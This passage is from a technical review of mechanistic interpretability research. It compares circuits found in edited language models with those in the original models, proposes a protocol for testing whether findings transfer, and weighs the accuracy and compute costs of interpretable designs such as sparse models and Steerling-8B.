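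Senthil Kumar's experiments make the most extensive comparison between an edited model and its original. He removes connections between components in rounds, training a small set of added weights after each round so that the reduced circuit still matches the original's predictions. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one the best standard search found in the unedited model, by a factor of 8.1 on average.

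The small circuits mostly consist of connections that already mattered in the original model. In the median case, the larger circuit taken from the original contained all of them, compared with 8 percent of an equal number of random connections. This overlap is partly due to the method, which starts from the original and deletes whatever seems least important. The small circuits also give the same answer as the original on 96.5 percent of new examples, and they help predict where the original goes wrong. Given one example that the original gets wrong and one it gets right, the small circuit's score ranks them correctly 89 percent of the time, against 65 percent for a circuit of the same size taken from the original. This comparison was possible in only 11 combinations, all from two of the four tasks.

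For indirect object identification, Senthil Kumar also ran the same intervention in both the small circuit and the unmodified model. According to the published account of GPT-2 Small, certain heads pass later heads information about which name to avoid. If that is right, swapping this information between two prompts should change the answer in a predictable way. The predicted change occurred in 93.0 percent of pairs in the small circuit but only 64.5 percent in the unmodified model. The rate was 3 percent for random connections and 0 for a deliberately false hypothesis.

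The original model therefore contains the mechanism, but the account fits it much less consistently than it fits the edited circuit. One likely reason is that the original can reach the answer in other ways. The edited circuit keeps all three main heads that copy the right name to the output, but drops three of the eight backup heads, which take over if the main ones fail. An analyst who studied only the edited circuit would describe a real mechanism but overestimate how much of the original's behaviour it controls.

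### Freezing the nonlinear parts during analysis

Because transfer is so uncertain, a researcher might prefer to leave the model unchanged and simplify only the analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The model makes its predictions as usual, and they treat the normalization scale, the attention weights and part of the activation function as constants only when computing gradients.

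Llama's activation function multiplies its input $x$ by $\text{sigmoid}(x)$. For an input of 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, so lowering the input to 0 reduces the output by 1.76. The ordinary gradient at 2 is 1.09, which predicts a reduction of 2.18. Holding the sigmoid constant at 0.88 predicts exactly 1.76. But this approximation is exact only when the input changes to zero. If the input falls to −1, it predicts a reduction of 2.64, while the real reduction is 2.03.

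Multiplication needs another rule. If a gated MLP multiplies 3 by 4, the usual method of multiplying each input by its gradient credits 12 to both factors, or 24 in total. Arora and colleagues halve the gradient at each multiplication, so each factor gets 6 and the total is right. A neuron's score is then

$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are its activations on two matched prompts and $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers.

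They tested this on subject–verb agreement, for example whether "have" or "has" should follow "The secretaries near the cars". They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, and switching off the same neurons almost eliminated it. Another task required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for separate steps, such as city to state, and changed the answer by steering them.

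The final tests run on the original model, so their results don't have to transfer to it, and the approximations affect only which neurons the method selects. But the method doesn't explain the parts it freezes. Because it holds attention weights constant, the scores don't explain why a head attends where it does. Because it also holds the normalization scale constant, confidence neurons get no credit.

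### Splitting an existing weight matrix

Yan and colleagues rewrite the weights instead. They approximate a matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$, choosing them to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2$$

over a sample of real inputs $h$, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each column of $A$ reads a few input coordinates, and the matching row of $B$ writes to a few output coordinates. The layer becomes a sum of simple paths, which a researcher can switch off one at a time.

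The error depends on the sample. A mistake in a direction that rarely occurs in the sample adds almost nothing to the error, so the approximation could fail on unfamiliar text for the same reason as the simplified bracket models. Yan and colleagues also have a version that uses no data and counts errors in all directions equally. This version doesn't depend on a sample, but it devotes part of its limited capacity to directions the model hardly uses.

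For a single matrix, the method needed less than 1 percent of the data that transcoders needed to reach a similar loss, and Yan and colleagues used it on a model with 27 billion weights. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small was harder because errors build up from layer to layer, so they had to fine-tune the nonzero entries, which turns the decomposition into another edited model. They also score each circuit against the model with the replaced matrices, so even a perfect score would not show that the circuit holds in the original model.

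### A protocol for testing transfer

An edited model can be valuable even if it only provides hypotheses, as long as the researcher then tests them in the original model. Suppose an attention head in an edited GPT-2 seems to copy a name to the last position. A convincing test of this in the original GPT-2 would have four steps.

1. Fix the prediction before looking at the original. The researcher writes down which activation to patch, how far the correct answer's logit should fall, and what result would count against the hypothesis. For example, patching this head should lower the logit by at least 1.5, while patching other heads in the same layer should lower it by less than 0.3.
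2. Train a fine-tuned control on the same text for the same number of steps, with every extra loss term that still makes sense without the edit.
3. Run the same intervention in the original, the control and the edited model, along with random components and a deliberately false hypothesis.
4. Repeat the test on new kinds of input, chosen so that rival explanations predict different results. Drori's prompts with two names of the same gender are a good example.

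The control helps show why a finding fails to carry over. If the logit falls by 2.0 in the edited model, 1.9 in the control and 0.6 in the original, most of the difference comes from fine-tuning. If it falls by only 0.6 in the control, the difference comes from the edit. A sparse model trained from scratch has no matching head to patch, so it needs a bridge. A useful control would then be a bridge between two dense models, which would show how well steering works without sparsity.

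Published studies have carried out parts of this protocol:

| Study | Fine-tuned control | Same intervention in both models | New kinds of input | Prediction fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baroni and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for confidence neurons | Partly, with The Pile | None reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Not applicable | Two channels, through bridges | Long lists, without a bridge | Only for the sparse model |
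| Draye and colleagues | Not for the circuits | Patching, to rank heads | None reported | None reported |
| Senthil Kumar | For circuit size | Yes, on one task | New examples of the same kinds | Circuit chosen before the final test |
| Friedman and colleagues | Not needed | No, only outputs and attention | Yes | None reported |

None of them completed all four steps for the same finding. Doing so on GPT-2 Small would take relatively little work, because researchers have already removed its normalization, made its attention sparse and trained controls for some of these edits. Indirect object identification would be a good test case, because the published account assigns roles to 26 attention heads, which gives researchers many separate predictions to check.

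## What the changes cost in accuracy and compute

Findings from an edited model may not hold in the original, so it matters how much accuracy the edit loses and how much extra compute it needs. Researchers report this in many ways, including nats of loss, percentage changes in perplexity, extra training data, and the size of the ordinary model that performs equally well.

### From nats to training compute

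Some of these conversions are exact. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a gap of 0.03 nats always means 3 percent higher perplexity. A percentage rise in loss corresponds to a different percentage rise in perplexity. For example, the 2.5 percent rise in loss that Kerce and Fox report is a 6 percent rise in perplexity.

Losses are comparable only if researchers measure them on the same text and in the same way. Baroni and colleagues report a loss of 3.10 for GPT-2 Small. Draye and colleagues report 3.48, probably mostly because they used texts of only 64 tokens, which give the model less context for its predictions. The difference of 0.38 nats is 19 times the 0.02 nats by which they allowed sparse attention to raise the loss.

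Converting a gap in loss into compute requires a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls as training compute grows. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained ordinary language models of various sizes at four compute budgets. For the best size at each budget, they found

$$L = a\,C^{-0.060}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training and $a$ is a constant. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of $L$ and an edited model with the same compute has a loss of $L + \Delta$. If both improve at the same rate, the edited model needs compute $C'$ to catch up, where

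$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L+\Delta}{L}\right)^{1/0.060}$$

For example, if the loss is 3.00 and the gap is 0.03 nats, the ratio of the losses is 1.01. Since $1.01^{16.7} = 1.18$, closing the gap would take 18 percent more training compute. Closing a gap of 0.05 nats would take 32 percent more, which helps explain why Heimersheim considers 0.05 nats significant by industry standards.

The extra compute needed to close a gap in loss depends on the starting point. At a loss of 2.00, closing a gap of 0.03 nats takes 28 percent more compute. This figure is a rough guide, because the power law behind it comes from budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations and assumes that designers divide extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. A plain power law also lets the loss fall towards zero, which can't happen because nobody can predict text perfectly. Madsen and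 colleagues fitted a curve with a lower limit and found a limit of 1.857 nats. Near such a limit, each further reduction of 0.03 nats takes far more compute.

### What an average loss hides

A rise of 0.03 nats in average loss can mean that the model gives every correct token a 3 percent lower probability. It can also mean that 99 percent of tokens are unaffected and the correct token's probability is 20 times lower in the other 1 percent. The edited GPT-2 XL's failure on three sequences of The Pile is a far more extreme case of such concentrated loss. Calibration can also get worse with little change in the loss, as it did in the edited GPT-2 Medium.

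Average loss is also a poor test of how well a model uses long contexts. The few words before a token are often enough to predict it, so if a model can no longer use distant text, its average loss may rise only slightly. Loss measured on 64-token texts, as for the sparse GPT-2, can't reveal this problem.

Performance on particular tasks can fall too. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, an interpretable model with 8 billion weights. During training, its loss levelled off, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell by about a quarter from its peak. They traced the fall to the training schedule, which gradually raised the typical share of hidden tokens from 20 to 80 percent. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, so this left it with little text to work from.

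### Why sparse weights are so expensive

Setting nearly all weights to zero causes the largest reported drop in efficiency. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If the power law above held over such a wide range, training an ordinary model with one-hundredth of the compute would raise its loss from 3.00 to 3.95.

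Current hardware saves little work when a network's zero weights are scattered. A graphics processor multiplies matrices fastest on dedicated units that process whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights, but the processor still fetches and multiplies all 32,768.

The processor's general-purpose units can skip the zeros, but on Nvidia's H100 they perform only about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with about 989 trillion for the special units. At that ratio, skipping zeros should be faster once fewer than 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only below about 1 percent, presumably because fetching scattered numbers is also slow.

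The special units support one regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights. This pattern can at most double the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually gained less. Even a chip designed for sparse networks would need wiring to send any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

Even if multiplying by a sparse weight matrix took no time, a training step would still take about a third of its original time. For each weight matrix, the step performs three multiplications of about equal size. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error signal back to earlier layers, and the third computes the gradient of the weights. Only the first two use the sparse matrix. The third multiplies activations by error signals and produces a gradient for every weight, including those at zero. The method needs these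 gradients to determine which zeroed weights become nonzero again, and there is no way to know which updates are large without computing them.

The optimizer, Adam, also stores two running averages for every weight. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important ones, training suffered noticeably.

They believe training could use much less compute. Instead of computing every gradient at every step, it could estimate which weights will be largest, or update that choice only occasionally. They would also like to revive neurons that have stopped activating, and to divide sparse networks into experts so that each token uses only some of the weights. In some experiments, networks that became sparse within the first few steps still reached a similar final loss, so training might not need its long dense phase at the start. But these changes to training would not make scattered weights easier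 for hardware to handle once the model is in use.

### Failed runs and tuning

Published losses usually come from runs that worked. If a third of all runs fail at the end, each success takes 1.5 runs on average. The losses Baroni and colleagues report, for example, do not include the compute used for restarts.

Gao and colleagues had to limit the size of the gradients to keep training stable, and they searched for a new learning rate in every experiment. Their circuit search adds 5,120 pruning runs per model for the 20 tasks before a person can start interpreting the circuits.

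New designs also lack well-tested default settings. Before training Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues tested seven design choices on models with about 1.5 billion weights. In these tests, the schedule that hid more and more tokens looked slightly better than a uniform one. They discovered how harmful that schedule was only in the full-scale run, which used 320 GPUs for 21 days (about 161,000 GPU-hours). They recovered the lost MMLU performance by training the model further on 150 billion tokens.

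### What Steerling-8B makes interpretable

Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B, offers the model to users through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that interpretable models perform well. Most of the network is a standard transformer with softmax attention, gated MLPs and RMSNorm. The main constraint comes after the last layer, where a concept module splits the final vector into three parts:

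$$h = h_{\text{labelled}} + h_{\text{unlabelled}} + \varepsilon$$

The labelled part is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, such as topics and writing styles. Guide Labs built this list from tags on millions of documents and trained the module to detect the concepts in the right passages. The unlabelled part works the same way, with 101,196 concepts that the model develops on its own. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is what the concepts don't capture. Only the unembedding comes after these three parts, so each logit is an exact sum of contributions from each concept and the remainder. Removing the final normalization from GPT-2 gives a similar sum over attention heads and MLPs.

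This kind of interpretability differs from circuit analysis. For the prompt "Rome is the capital of", the module could show that a concept for Italian geography added 2 to the logit of "Italy", but not which head carried the information from "Rome" or which neurons used it. Madsen and colleagues likewise describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specific questions, not a claim about every neuron or head.

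They also explain outputs by estimating how much each input token mattered and by retrieving training passages that resemble the output. They make the estimates by averaging gradients along a path from the vector for a hidden token to the token's real vector. They don't claim that the retrieved passages caused the output.

The exact sum is informative only if most of the prediction goes through the concepts. The concepts account for 88 percent of the logits, measured by the absolute sizes of the contributions. This measure can be misleading when contributions cancel. Suppose the labelled concepts add 5 to a logit, the unlabelled ones subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. The concepts then score 90 percent, even though the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2. The 88 percent also includes the unlabelled concepts, which have no human definition to begin with.

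### The scaling experiments and the comparison with other models

To test whether the module slows improvement as compute grows, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of model with and without it. One type predicts the next token, and the other fills in hidden tokens. With the module, the exponent in the scaling law changed from −0.060 to −0.070 for the first type and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the second. A more negative exponent indicates faster improvement with compute, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the change to a handicap in the smallest models, where the module makes up 89 percent of all weights, compared with about 4 percent in Steerling-8B.

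The paper concludes that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty, but the evidence for this is limited. It describes its range as three orders of magnitude, but within any one type of model the largest budget is only 17 or 31 times the smallest, depending on the type. A change in exponent also doesn't show how many nats the module adds to the loss at equal compute.

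Steerling-8B, which is much larger than the models used to predict its loss, had a loss of 2.72 rather than the predicted 2.61. Madsen and colleagues present this as a success, and their prediction was far closer than the 2.25 that a plain power law gives. But with the exponent of −0.072, the gap of 0.11 nats corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute. They report no model of the same size without the module, so the module's own effect at 8 billion weights is unknown.

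Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8. It beat Llama 2 and an early DeepSeek model but was well behind OLMo 2, which averaged 67.3. LLaDA, which also fills in hidden tokens, scored 61.8. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B was further behind, averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks compared with 45.4 for five other models.

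Steerling-8B is therefore usable, but the comparison can't show how much making it interpretable reduced its accuracy. Its lower scores could come from the module, the smaller compute budget, the flawed schedule or the small amount of mathematics and code in its training text.

### Whether interpretability has to cost capability

Madsen and colleagues reject the idea that interpretability reduces capability. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further and call the trade-off an artefact of model design. They define a model as interpretable if its concepts mean what its user takes them to mean, its predictions depend only on those concepts, and it combines them simply enough for the user to follow.

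They accept that a model restricted in this way usually loses information, so they add an unrestricted part:

$$f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z)$$

Here $F$ predicts from the concepts $c$ alone. Training fits $F$ without $r$, then fits $r$ to correct the errors that remain. This keeps $r$ from learning what $F$ could predict from the concepts, and a user can switch $r$ off and still have an intact interpretable model.

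Barbiero and colleagues tested the idea in small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding the unrestricted part closed most of the gap. They say in the abstract that the interpretable models match ordinary ones, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. When they switched the unrestricted part off, perplexity rose to roughly that of the concept-only model.

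So the interpretable part did not become accurate, and most of the recovered accuracy came through the part that nobody can interpret. Madsen and colleagues found something similar when they removed the remainder $\varepsilon$ from a 1.5-billion-weight model. Its loss rose well above that of the model with the remainder, and its accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36, so they kept the remainder in Steerling-8B. Both experiments suggest that adding an interpretable part to a model reduces performance only slightly, but that forcing every prediction through that part reduces it a lot.

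Making the explanations short enough to read can also reduce accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues found that Steerling-8B's predictions depended on about 500 of its labelled concepts. They could cut this to 16, but the predictions got worse.

The sparse models of Gao and colleagues suggest a trade-off between small circuits and low loss, which wider models reduced but did not remove. Barbiero and colleagues say that sparse weights and SoLU meet none of their three conditions. Their reason is that these methods restrict how a model computes without fixing what its parts mean, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things.

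Surveys are more cautious than either group of optimists. *Unboxing the Black Box* leaves open whether single-meaning neurons reduce performance. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers on finding and adjusting the relevant parts of existing models instead. That approach avoids the drawbacks of a new architecture, but it leaves in place the nonlinear parts that make analysis inexact.

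### The methods compared

The table gives the largest model for which each study reports a usable comparison. A positive change means a higher loss.

| Change | Study | Largest model | Change in loss (nats) | Retraining | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scale instead of normalization | Baroni and colleagues | 1.5 billion weights | +0.025 | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned control |
| Dynamic Tanh | Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 0.00 | From scratch | Same design with RMSNorm |
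| SoLU with an extra LayerNorm | Elhage and colleagues | 50 billion | Usually within 0.01 | From scratch | Ordinary model |
| Bilinear MLPs | Pearce and colleagues | 1.1 billion | About +0.05 | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned control |
| Sparse attention | Draye and colleagues | 7 billion | About +0.04 | Fine-tuning | Original model |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, no normalization | Somani | 124 million | +0.072 | From scratch, then fine-tuning | Ordinary model |
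| Two residual streams | Kerce and Fox | Under 30 million | Probably about +0.15 | From scratch | Model with one stream |
| Nearly all weights zero | Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute for similar ability | From scratch | Dense models |
| Concept module | Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion | Not reported at this size | From scratch | Other developers' models |

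Dynamic Tanh and SoLU lose the least performance at the largest model sizes, but they also give an analyst only limited help, because Dynamic Tanh is still nonlinear and SoLU's extra LayerNorm undoes part of its effect.
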